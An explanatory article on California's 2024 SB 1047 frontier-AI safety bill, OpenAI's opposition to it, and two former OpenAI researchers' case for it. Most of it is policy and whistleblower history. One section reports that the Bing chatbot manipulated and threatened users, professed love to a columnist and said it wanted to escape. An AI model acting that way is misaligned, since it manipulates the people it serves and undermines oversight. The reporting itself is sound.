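# Former OpenAI employees' support for California's SB 1047 and OpenAI's opposition to it

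## Background: the bill, the voluntary promises and the two former employees

SB 1047, formally the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have placed legal safety duties on the companies that build the most powerful AI models. The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, opposed the bill. William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, two researchers who had resigned from OpenAI earlier that year, urged California to adopt it. They cited OpenAI's conduct as a reason voluntary safety promises were not enough.

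### Frontier models and the fear of catastrophe

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A company trains one by running vast amounts of text and other data through a network of numerical parameters, called weights, and adjusting them until the model performs well. Anyone who has a copy of the weights has the model, so safety plans often discuss theft. The term "frontier" is deliberately relative. The companies that signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 defined frontier AI as general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced models. The text is in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

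Researchers who feared catastrophe from such models worried that someone might misuse one to help build a biological weapon or attack a power grid. They also worried about loss of control, where a model acting with little supervision does grave damage that nobody asked for. The opening findings of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) cover weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. Current and former AI company workers went further in the Right to Warn open letter of June 2024, writing of a loss of control that could end in human extinction. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis for legislators, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), mentions that letter on its first page.

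The evidence of risk was thin, and the bill's supporters more or less conceded this. The same analysis described the bill's target as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". Senator Scott Wiener's office, in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, cited a survey in which 73% of AI researchers had "substantial" or "extreme" concern about AI falling into the hands of dangerous groups. The survey measured researchers' concern, not the likelihood of harm. Other prominent researchers, including Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, opposed the bill. A later analysis from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted a warning that early measures based on limited evidence may prove useless, while waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared if capabilities jump.

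### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. Three advocacy groups sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice.

A definition that changes with the field is awkward in a statute, so Wiener's bill defined the models it covered by computing power and money. Training a covered model generally had to both use more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. A company that fine-tuned a covered model, meaning trained it further, also came under the bill if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computing thresholds but could not have lowered the dollar figures, so a start-up with a small budget would have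 stayed outside the bill.

The duties aimed at one class of outcome, which the bill called critical harm:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model carries out or gives precise instructions for
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a serious crime for a person
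- other grave harms of comparable severity.

The model had to cause the harm or "materially enable" it. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count, so a developer would not have been responsible for a model that repeated a public web page. The bill did not cover biased decisions, deepfakes or lost jobs.

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, build the capability to shut it down promptly, and adopt a written safety and security protocol. The protocol would have had to describe the tests for critical harm, the safeguards, and the conditions under which the company would shut the model down, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it. The company would then have had to carry out the protocol as written, put senior staff in charge of compliance, and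 publish a copy, redacted only where public safety, trade secrets or confidentiality law required it.

Opponents called the bill's shutdown requirement a "kill switch". It applied only to training runs and copies under the developer's control, so a company that had publicly released a model's weights did not have to shut down other people's copies.

The bill would also have required the developer, before releasing a model, to assess whether it could cause critical harm, keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to install safeguards. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer would have been barred from releasing the model or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. The chief technology officer or a more senior executive would have signed an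 annual statement of compliance for the state's Attorney General, and the company would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident. Workers who took concerns about a model to the state would have been protected.

Under the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (AGORA's plain-text copy, 2024), California's Attorney General would have enforced the law through civil suits. A court could have imposed a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30% for a later one. For a model that took $100 million of computing power to train, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million. But these penalties applied only if the violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A company that ignored its own protocol without causing such harm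 or an imminent threat would have faced at most a court order.

Still, the protocol a developer wrote for itself would have had some legal weight. A court deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care would have considered how good the protocol was, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how it compared with rivals' protocols.

### The August amendments and the votes

In California, either house of the legislature can amend a bill in committee or on the floor. Both houses must pass the same text, so if the second house changes the bill, the first votes on it again. The governor can then sign the bill, veto it, or let it become law without a signature. Overriding a veto requires a two-thirds vote in each house.

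SB 1047 went through ten amended versions. The important changes came on 15 August 2024, after criticism from industry, academics and open-source developers. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that some people thought the changes weakened the bill but made it more likely to pass the Assembly. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at one of the sponsoring groups, listed them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. He had an interest in presenting the result as reasonable, but his list matches the final text on the main points. The table compares the final bill with the version that the Assembly committee considered in June.

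| Matter | June 2024 version | Final bill |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's standard | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" |
| State oversight | A new Frontier Model Division, under a board of five | The existing Government Operations Agency, with a board of nine to approve its rules |
| Safety and security protocol | Copy to the Division | Redacted copy to the public and the Attorney General, who could demand the full text |
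| Outside audits | From 2028 | From 2026 |

Wiener also dropped the penalty of perjury for false certifications and limited the main fines to cases of harm or imminent danger. The bill's text before August would have let the Attorney General seek those fines before there was harm or imminent danger.

"Reasonable care" is the ordinary standard of negligence law, the care that a sensible person would take in the same position. An unsigned explainer favourable to the bill, *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, pointed out that AI developers already owed this duty under existing law, which made it easier to defend the bill against the charge that it was novel. The bill's additions were mostly the duties that remained after the August amendments: a written protocol, a shutdown capability, testing before release, a ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk, audits, incident reports and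 protection for whistleblowers. These duties began before training, whereas existing negligence law mostly applies after someone has been hurt.

The Senate first passed the bill on 21 May by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly passed the amended text on 28 August by 48 to 16, and the Senate approved the Assembly's changes the next day by 30 to 9, according to the action history in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). Press releases from Wiener's office give different totals for the August votes, 49 to 15 in the Assembly and 29 to 9 in the Senate.

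### The promises companies had already made

Wiener liked to say that SB 1047 "codifies commitments that the largest AI companies have already voluntarily made", referring to two sets of promises.

Seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made the first set of voluntary promises at the White House on 21 July 2023. According to the fact sheet in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), they promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and to share information about risks with governments and one another. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, help outsiders report vulnerabilities, develop ways to mark AI-generated content, and publish their systems' capabilities and limits. The remaining promises concerned research on social risks and the use of AI for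 problems such as cancer and climate change.

The companies presented the voluntary commitments as a stopgap. OpenAI reproduced the full list on its website, including a line that the commitments should last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The same line is in the September 2023 version of the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*. The line does not specify whether these would be state or federal regulations.

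The second set of promises came at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, the same day the California Senate first voted on the bill. Sixteen companies, again including OpenAI, agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Each company was to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, explain how it would keep risks below them, and, in the extreme case, "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". This promise was much stronger than any on the White House list. In the UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice-president of global affairs, welcomed the agreement and compared it with the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's plan for dangerous capabilities. In the same release, Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers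 and later a supporter of SB 1047, said that the voluntary commitment would "obviously" need regulation beside it.

Nobody could directly force the companies to keep these promises. Orzechowski, Wray and Shao (2023), lawyers writing about the White House list, explained that the commitments were neither a statute nor a regulation. No agency was responsible for checking them, and a breach carried no penalty. The Federal Trade Commission did have an indirect route, since it can act against companies that deceive consumers, and a broken public promise might count as deception. But someone would first have to show that a company had broken its promise, and the wording made this hard. At Seoul the companies chose their own thresholds, with outside input, and reserved the right to change their approach if they explained why.

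*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies on what they had publicly shown of their efforts to keep the 2023 promises. OpenAI came first with 83%, and Apple, which had signed later, came last with 13%. This counts against presenting OpenAI as the worst of the signatories, but it is limited evidence that OpenAI kept its promises. The scores rest on public information, so a company can do well while its staff know of failures that outsiders cannot see. The scores are also limited because, as the same study found, much of the promises' wording was vague and the White House had set up no way to monitor compliance.

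Wiener's claim that the bill only turned promises into law was largely right about testing and written safety plans. At Seoul, companies had already committed to assessing severe risks and holding back any model they could not make safe. They had not agreed to an annual outside audit, a deadline for reporting incidents, or having a court, rather than the company itself, judge whether its care had been reasonable.

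### William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo

William Saunders joined OpenAI in 2021 as a researcher on the alignment team, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. The company later turned this team into Superalignment, which worked on how to control systems more intelligent than people. Saunders first helped develop ways for one language model to find mistakes in another's output, then managed a team of four that studied the inner workings of language models. He resigned on 15 February 2024, after three years at the company. In interviews that summer, he compared OpenAI's leadership to the builders of the Titanic. He said they were putting new products ahead of safety, and that he did not want to be working there when something went badly wrong.

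Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher. He had previously studied philosophy and written forecasts of AI progress, and forecasting remained a large part of his work at the company. He left in April 2024 because, he said, he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. When he left, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company.

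Both men had left OpenAI months before it publicly opposed SB 1047 in August, and neither resigned over the bill. They then wrote a joint letter to California's leaders, in which they said they had joined OpenAI to help make its systems safe and had left because they no longer trusted the company to develop them safely, honestly and responsibly.

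## April to July 2024: resignations, exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter

In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) attributed that loss of trust to the agreements OpenAI asked them to sign when they left, an early test of GPT-4 in India, the Bing chatbot's behaviour towards users, a security breach, the dismissal of a colleague, and the departure of senior safety researchers. Some of this happened in 2022 and 2023, but most of it became a public dispute between April and July 2024. Some of the reasons are stronger than others. OpenAI admitted the main facts about the exit agreements, but Microsoft ran the test in India, and Saunders and Kokotajlo offered little more than a link to a newspaper article about the security breach.

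### The exit agreements

Like many technology companies, OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity that vested over time. Employees who resign normally expect to keep their vested equity, because they have already earned it. In May 2024, Vox reporter Kelsey Piper revealed that OpenAI had been threatening to take it away from departing employees who would not promise to stay quiet.

OpenAI's separation letter gave departing employees with vested units (the form their equity took) 60 days to sign a release of claims, a promise not to sue, or lose the units. The agreement also contained non-disclosure and non-disparagement terms. Piper wrote, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison copied onto his blog, that these terms forbade former employees to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives. Even acknowledging that the non-disclosure agreement existed would break it. Anyone who refused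 to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, which Piper thought was probably worth millions of dollars.

Employers sometimes pay departing staff not to criticise them, usually through severance, but OpenAI was offering people only what they already owned. The secrecy term made this worse for outsiders, because they could not tell whether a former researcher who never criticised the company was content or had signed the agreement, and the researcher could not explain without breaking it.

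Kokotajlo refused to sign. He told the New York Times, in a June 2024 report that NZ Herald republished, that his vested equity was worth roughly $1.7 million. That was most of what he owned, and he was willing to give it all up. Fortune (2024) described him as having sacrificed his share, which seems too strong. Later in May, OpenAI told former employees in a memo that it had not cancelled anyone's vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. If that is accurate, Kokotajlo kept his stake, though he could not have known he would when he refused. Jacob Hilton, another former OpenAI researcher, wrote publicly on 24 May about the threat to his own vested equity.

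In a post quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity. He said OpenAI had never used it, and that he hadn't known about it but should have. He also said it was one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running the company.

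Vox then obtained company documents that made Altman's ignorance of the terms harder to believe. Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI executive, had signed the separation letter with the 60-day deadline, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disclosure agreement. Altman's signature was on some of the company documents. Chief executives sign many documents without reading every clause, so his signature proves only that he had the opportunity to know about the terms, and what he did know remains in dispute.

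Altman's point that OpenAI never took anyone's equity is also a weaker defence than it sounds. A threat to take equity has worked once the departing employee signs, and the company only needs to carry it out against people who refuse to sign or later speak up.

Soon after the story was published, OpenAI announced that it would drop non-disparagement terms from its standard departure papers and release former employees from the ones they had signed. Its spokesperson Hannah Wong later confirmed to The Markup, for the article *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*, that the company had removed the terms. The separate duty of confidentiality, which covers what a worker may reveal about a company's products and research, remained in place and became the main subject of the open letter in June.

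### GPT-4 in India

Microsoft has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and builds products on its models. The two companies had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to review powerful models before their public release. Microsoft said in a description of its safety policies that the board's processes dated to 2021. A model that reached any of the capability thresholds the companies had agreed on needed a review before its first release or before either company built it into a product.

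Kokotajlo told the New York Times that this process had failed at an important moment. In 2022, he said, Microsoft quietly began testing a new version of Bing in India that some OpenAI employees believed contained GPT-4, which OpenAI did not release until March 2023. He had heard that Microsoft had not got the board's approval. The board learned of the tests from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users and, by his account, did nothing to stop Microsoft from rolling it out more widely.

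The Markup put the number of users at a few thousand and described the episode as a violation that Kokotajlo said he had witnessed. He had claimed less in his earlier account to the New York Times, because he had learned of the missing approval from someone else, though he was well placed to hear about it.

People in India were certainly talking to some version of the chatbot. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reported a public test there in November 2022, and complaints that the chatbot went off the rails in long conversations. The dispute was about which model they were talking to, and Microsoft's account of that changed:

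- In February 2023 a spokesperson told Semafor that the company had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, based on "earlier models".
- In June 2024 another spokesperson, Frank Shaw, told the New York Times that the India tests had used neither GPT-4 nor any other OpenAI model.
- Microsoft later confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), which placed the confirmation after a New Yorker investigation of April 2026.

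The February 2023 statement could be true of the early years. Mikhail Parakhin, a Microsoft executive who worked on Bing, told users that the first version had run on a model called Turing-Megatron, and that the version launched in 2023 ran on the best model OpenAI had produced. Shaw's denial contradicts the later confirmation. The OpenAI employees whose suspicions Kokotajlo passed on were right about the choice of model.

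Microsoft does not seem to have conceded that the test went ahead without approval. Shaw said that Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after "a predecessor to the safety board" had reviewed and approved it. It is unclear what this predecessor was if the board's own processes dated from 2021. A review before the 2023 release also would not show that one took place before the 2022 test.

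Other accounts support Kokotajlo. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises an excerpt from a book by Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who drew on insiders. According to Hagey, Altman failed to tell OpenAI's board of directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the joint committee's approval. She also reported that in winter 2022 Altman told the directors the committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Helen Toner, a director, later learned it had approved only one. Hagey's insiders may have got their information from the same people as Kokotajlo, so the accounts might not be independent.

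OpenAI's directors fired Altman in November 2023 over concerns about his candour, and he returned within days. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* named the India deployment as one of the red flags that led to the firing.

The subject came up again in 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial. Tasha McCauley, another of the directors who had removed Altman, testified that the board had been hearing about a "toxic culture" in which others copied dishonest behaviour (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). The jury sided with OpenAI and Altman (KTVU, *Live updates*, 2026). But Musk's claim was for breach of charitable trust, and the judge told the lawyers that it was "not a trial on the safety of AI" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026), so the verdict provides very little evidence about India either way.

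In their August letter, Saunders and Kokotajlo called the test a "direct violation of OpenAI's internal safety procedures" but did not mention that Microsoft had carried it out. A reader of the letter alone would probably assume that OpenAI had released the model itself. If Kokotajlo and Hagey are right, OpenAI was still at fault because it let Microsoft continue after finding out, and because its chief executive did not tell the directors.

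### The Bing chatbot

Microsoft announced the new Bing in February 2023 and opened it to a limited group of users. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, talked to it for two hours and was left "deeply unsettled" and "even frightened", as Mollman (2023) reported. The chatbot had produced messages saying that its name was Sydney, that it was in love with Roose, that he was not happily married, and that it wanted to escape the search engine. Fortune (2023) described Microsoft and OpenAI racing to reassure the public after this and similar exchanges. A Microsoft spokesperson told Semafor that the company was still testing the chatbot and gathering feedback.

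In the August letter, the two men charge that the chatbot "threatened and attempted to manipulate users", and they link to articles in Time and the New York Times. Roose's conversation is decent evidence of attempted manipulation, because a program that keeps telling a married man that he does not love his wife is producing manipulative text, whatever is happening inside it. The two men relied on the Time article for the threats.

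OpenAI's share of the responsibility is harder to judge. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about integrating its early model into Bing, specifically flagging "inaccurate or bizarre" responses. Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses* relayed the report and concluded that Microsoft seemed to have gone ahead anyway.

On that account, OpenAI's staff spotted the danger and told the right people, which counts in the company's favour. The account also suggests that a warning from the company that built the model was not enough to delay the product. Saunders and Kokotajlo worded their charge carefully, writing only that OpenAI "provided technology" to the chatbot and leaving out the warning.

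### The security breach and Leopold Aschenbrenner

Saunders and Kokotajlo also accused OpenAI of claiming "strict internal security controls" despite a "major security breach" and a series of other security concerns. Altman had made the claim about strict controls in written testimony to a United States Senate committee in May 2023. They linked their mention of the breach to a New York Times article of 4 July 2024 about a hack at the company.

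They did not say when the breach happened or what the hacker took, and they gave no examples of the other concerns. These details matter because some breaches are much more serious than others. The worst case would be the theft of a model's weights, because the thief could then remove its safeguards. They did not allege that this happened. A breach casts some doubt on Altman's assurance to the Senate, but a company can have strict controls and still suffer one, so the letter alone does not show that the assurance was false.

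The next charge was that OpenAI had "fired a colleague in part for raising concerns about security practices". The colleague was Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on the Superalignment team. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 along with Pavel Izmailov, another researcher who had been on the team. Reports at the time said they were dismissed for allegedly leaking information.

The dispute over Aschenbrenner's dismissal is about OpenAI's motive. On this question, Saunders and Kokotajlo pointed to a Business Insider article about an interview with Aschenbrenner. Both he and OpenAI have an interest in the answer. The words "in part" allow for both explanations, since a company can have a legitimate complaint about a leak and also be glad to lose an employee who keeps criticising its security. If his warnings did contribute, the dismissal would be retaliation against a worker for reporting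 a risk. An outsider would need OpenAI's internal records to judge, and the public argument has mostly gone on without them.

### Jan Leike's resignation

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its co-founders, and Jan Leike led the Superalignment team, where Saunders had worked. Both resigned in May 2024. Sutskever had voted to remove Altman the previous November but quickly changed his mind. Leike explained his resignation in a series of public posts, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a back seat to shiny products" and that the company was "long overdue in getting incredibly serious about the implications of AGI".

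Leike undoubtedly wrote the lines that Saunders and Kokotajlo quoted, but they express a general judgement and describe no incident that anyone could check. The judgement carries weight because Leike, as joint head of Superalignment, was in a better position than almost anyone to see whether safety work got the staff and attention it needed.

Kokotajlo said that in 2023 he told Altman the company should "pivot to safety" and put more effort into guarding against risks and less into improving its models. According to Kokotajlo, Altman claimed to agree, but not much changed. When Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024, he wrote to his team that OpenAI's staff were "rushing forward regardless and rationalising our actions".

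OpenAI denied that it had stopped caring about safety. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, told the New York Times that the company was proud of its record of providing the most capable and safest AI systems. After the Superalignment team's two leaders left, OpenAI moved the team's work to other parts of the organisation. The Sun Journal reported that a representative said another safety group, the preparedness team, had the full support of top executives. In late May, OpenAI also announced a new safety and security committee as it began training its next flagship model.

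These replies describe teams and committees, but Leike's complaint was that OpenAI favored product launches when they competed with safety. A company could have several safety teams and still launch products too early. Leike's posts also do not show that any particular launch was unsafe, and a safety researcher who loses an argument over resources may well conclude that his employer has its priorities wrong.

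### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024 thirteen people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the Right to Warn letter. Leike and Sutskever did not sign it, although their exits encouraged others to speak out. Eleven of the signatories came from OpenAI. Five former employees signed by name: Hilton, Kokotajlo, Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. Two more former employees and four current ones signed anonymously, and Kokotajlo said that the current staff feared retaliation. The other two signatories were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there and had previously been at Anthropic. Nanda was the only current employee of these companies to sign by name.

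Three prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

The signatories began from a gap in information. AI companies know a great deal that the public does not about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work. They had only weak obligations to share any of it with governments, and none to share it with anyone else. Until governments could oversee the companies effectively, the signatories argued, current and former employees were among the few people who could hold them to account, and confidentiality agreements stopped those employees from speaking to anyone except the company itself. They asked AI companies to commit to four things:

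1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that ban criticism over risks, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity or other earned benefits.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with its board, with regulators, and with an independent organisation that has relevant expertise.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism, in which workers may raise risks with the public as well as with those bodies, provided they protect trade secrets.
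4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The last request was the most controversial because it would let an employee publish company secrets. But the signatories accepted that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily, and that once a company had a proper anonymous process, workers should use it first. Where no such process existed, they wanted workers to remain free to go to the public.

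OpenAI had largely granted the first request two weeks earlier, at least for its own departing staff, when it dropped its non-disparagement terms. The other three requests concerned confidentiality. The signatories wrote that ordinary whistleblower protection is inadequate because it covers reports of illegal activity, "whereas many of the risks we are concerned about are not yet regulated".

Suppose an engineer believes that a new model would help an amateur make a dangerous virus, and that the company is about to release it after hasty tests. If no law requires the company to test the model, the release may well be legal. If so, the engineer would be reporting something legal, and the company may be able to dismiss him for it or sue him for breaching confidentiality. He would be much better protected if he reported the company for falsifying its tax returns. Lawrence Lessig, a legal scholar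 who represented the group without charge, said that employees were "an important line of safety defence" and that fear of retribution would shut it down.

The letter had sceptics. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observed that most OpenAI employees seemed content and that jobs there were still highly sought after. The New York Times noted that some of the group had ties to effective altruism, a movement that critics accuse of promoting doomsday scenarios. Kokotajlo put the chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70%.

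A man with that forecast may see carelessness in ordinary corporate disorganization, so his general impressions of OpenAI's culture deserve less weight. But the forecast gives little reason to doubt that the clause existed, since Altman had already confirmed it. Most employees' contentment is also weaker evidence than it might be, because the four current employees who signed the letter were unwilling to give their names.

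### OpenAI's policy and the complaint to the SEC

Held said in response to the letter that OpenAI agreed rigorous debate was crucial and already had "avenues for employees to express their concerns", including an anonymous integrity hotline. Another spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, told The Markup that company policy protected employees' right to raise issues, including with government agencies from the local to the national level.

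This met the requests only in part. If the company runs the hotline, staff who use it are still complaining to the organisation they are worried about, which is what the signatories objected to. The promise about government agencies went further by covering regulators, but it did not cover the public or an independent expert body, and the company could change its own policy. Neither spokesperson addressed the request to protect people who publish confidential information as a last resort.

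In July 2024, a group of former OpenAI employees urged the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements. The Markup described the alleged wrong as a possible violation of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI risks, which is a surprising basis for a complaint to a securities regulator.

If OpenAI's agreements restricted what workers could tell regulators, they contradicted the policy that Bourgeois described. If they did not, the complaint would be much weaker. The complaint asked an agency to investigate, which is evidence that some former employees thought the agreements were unlawful but does not establish that they were.

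### How far the record supports each item

In the table, "documented" means a published document or first-hand record supports the item, "conceded" means the company concerned has admitted it, and "contested" means the parties disagree or the evidence cannot settle it.

| Item | Grade | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Exit agreements that put vested equity at risk | Documented and conceded by OpenAI | Whether Altman knew |
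| GPT-4 test in India | Use of GPT-4 conceded by Microsoft, according to Madhyamam; lack of approval contested | What OpenAI did when it found out |
| Bing chatbot's behaviour | Documented | How far OpenAI was to blame, since it reportedly warned Microsoft |
| Security breach | Documented in the press | How serious it was, and whether Altman's assurance to the Senate was false |
| Dismissal of Aschenbrenner | Dismissal documented; motive contested | Whether his security warnings played a part |
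| Leike's resignation statement | Words documented; judgement contested | Whether product launches did override safety work |
| Claim that non-disclosure agreements were unlawful | Complaint to the SEC documented; violation contested | Whether the agreements restricted reports to regulators |

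## June to August 2024: whistleblower protection in the bill

The Right to Warn letter asked AI companies to change their own rules. Two weeks later, a California Assembly committee took up SB 1047, which gave legislators a chance to require some of those changes by law. The final bill would have protected workers who reported a dangerous model even if the company had broken no law, which the letter had complained that existing protections did not do. But it would have covered only reports to two state officials, and only by workers at companies that had trained a covered model or at those companies' contractors.

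### From the March draft to the July draft

SB 1047 had a whistleblower clause before Vox published its story on OpenAI's exit agreements and about two months before the Right to Warn letter. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), a staff analysis for a hearing on 2 April, describes the clause as it stood in the draft of 20 March. A developer could not stop an employee from giving information to the Attorney General, or retaliate against the employee for doing so, if the employee had reasonable cause to believe the information showed the developer breaking the bill's rules. The developer also had to tell staff working on covered models about these rights.

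The clause was much the same in June, when the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered the bill. The committee's analysis for the hearing on 18 June opens with three paragraphs of the letter, though it misdates the letter by two days and attributes it to OpenAI staff alone. The committee's staff used the letter mainly as an argument for the bill as a whole. The paragraphs they chose cover the risks of AI and the companies' financial reasons to avoid oversight, but not the complaint about confidentiality agreements. The analysis summarises the existing whistleblower clause and, near the end, lists "expanding whistleblower protections" among the things Wiener had promised to keep working on with the Assembly Judiciary Committee.

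The Markup was probably referring to that promise when it reported that the protections grew after a recommendation from the Privacy committee in June. The committee approved the bill 8 to 0. The Judiciary Committee approved it 9 to 1 on 2 July, and a new text followed the next day, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024).

The wider protection seems to date from that July text. According to a digest on Plural Policy's *Scott Wiener* page, the bill extends the ban on silencing employees to a developer's contractors and subcontractors, and lets the Labor Commissioner, who handles complaints about employers, sue alongside the Attorney General. The digest still mentions the Frontier Model Division, which Wiener dropped in August, so it must describe an earlier text. Just before the August amendments, The Markup also reported that workers could go to either official about any AI model capable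 of causing critical harm.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Democrat who chaired the Privacy committee, told The Markup that she had helped add the protections because people in the industry said they felt muzzled by punitive non-disclosure agreements. She argued that Californians would not feel comfortable using new AI products unless the people building them could report dangerous practices without fear of retaliation. She also thought protection should extend beyond known risks, since these systems "may be capable of causing harms that we cannot yet predict".

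The final clause was narrower than that. A worker could report a model only for a risk of critical harm. An unpredicted harm would have counted only if it was grave enough to meet that definition.

The insiders probably broadened SB 1047's whistleblower protection, though they did not introduce it. The March clause applied only if a company was breaking the bill's rules. The final clause also applied "even if the employer is not out of compliance with any law", which is very close to the letter's point that many AI risks are not yet regulated. Bauer-Kahan's account also supports the view that the insiders influenced the change. The Judiciary Committee or the bill's sponsors might have chosen the same wording without the letter, but the timing makes that less likely.

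### What changed in August

Wiener's August amendments rewrote much of the bill but seem to have left the whistleblower clauses mostly unchanged. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) shows the same whistleblower section in the 22 August version and the final bill, so any changes came before then. The digests show that the Labor Commissioner lost the power to sue under the bill, though workers could still report to the Commissioner.

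| Matter | March to June | July | Final bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers that could not silence workers | Developers of covered models | Also their contractors and subcontractors | As in July |
| Protected recipients | Attorney General | Attorney General and Labor Commissioner | As in July |
| What a worker could report | Breaches of the bill's rules | Also models capable of critical harm | Breaches, and any model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if legal |
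| Who could sue for the state | Attorney General | Attorney General or Labor Commissioner | Attorney General |

Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, had offered to support the bill if Wiener made several changes. The Markup named only one of them, the abolition of the Frontier Model Division, so it is unclear from its report whether Anthropic also wanted changes to the whistleblower clauses. The protection for reporting legal but dangerous models survived, so if anyone asked Wiener to limit the clauses to breaches of the law, he did not agree.

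The abolition of the Division affected whistleblowers indirectly. In the June draft, one of its jobs was to advise the Attorney General on possible violations. If an engineer had sent the Attorney General test results suggesting that a model could help someone design a pathogen, the Division's specialists could have helped interpret them. The final bill gave the remaining state agency no such job, so the Attorney General would have had to find the expertise elsewhere.

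The Markup found that Meta, Microsoft and Google had said little about the bill's whistleblower clauses in long letters to legislators. Google declined to comment, Meta did not make its California policy lead available, and OpenAI repeated its earlier statement about its own whistleblower policy. The objections that the committee's analysis quotes from two trade groups, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Chamber of Progress, are about liability, cost and competition. The companies may not have minded the clauses, or they may have thought it would look bad to attack them so soon after the news about the exit agreements.

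### Who could report, and what they had to believe

The main prohibitions protecting whistleblowers in the bill that the California Legislature passed applied to "a developer of a covered model" and to that developer's contractors and subcontractors. A company became a developer by training a covered model, or by fine-tuning one with enough computing power and money, regardless of the company's size or fame. These clauses would not have applied to a large company that had only trained smaller models.

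The bill defined employees broadly, including corporate officers as well as any contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers who worked on assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical harm. A freelance biologist hired to test whether a company's model gave useful help with pathogens would have qualified, and so would a professor who advised on those tests without pay. This was sensible, since AI companies often ask outsiders to test for the most serious dangers. The San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* explains that SB 53, the 2025 law, covers fewer people and fewer kinds of problem.

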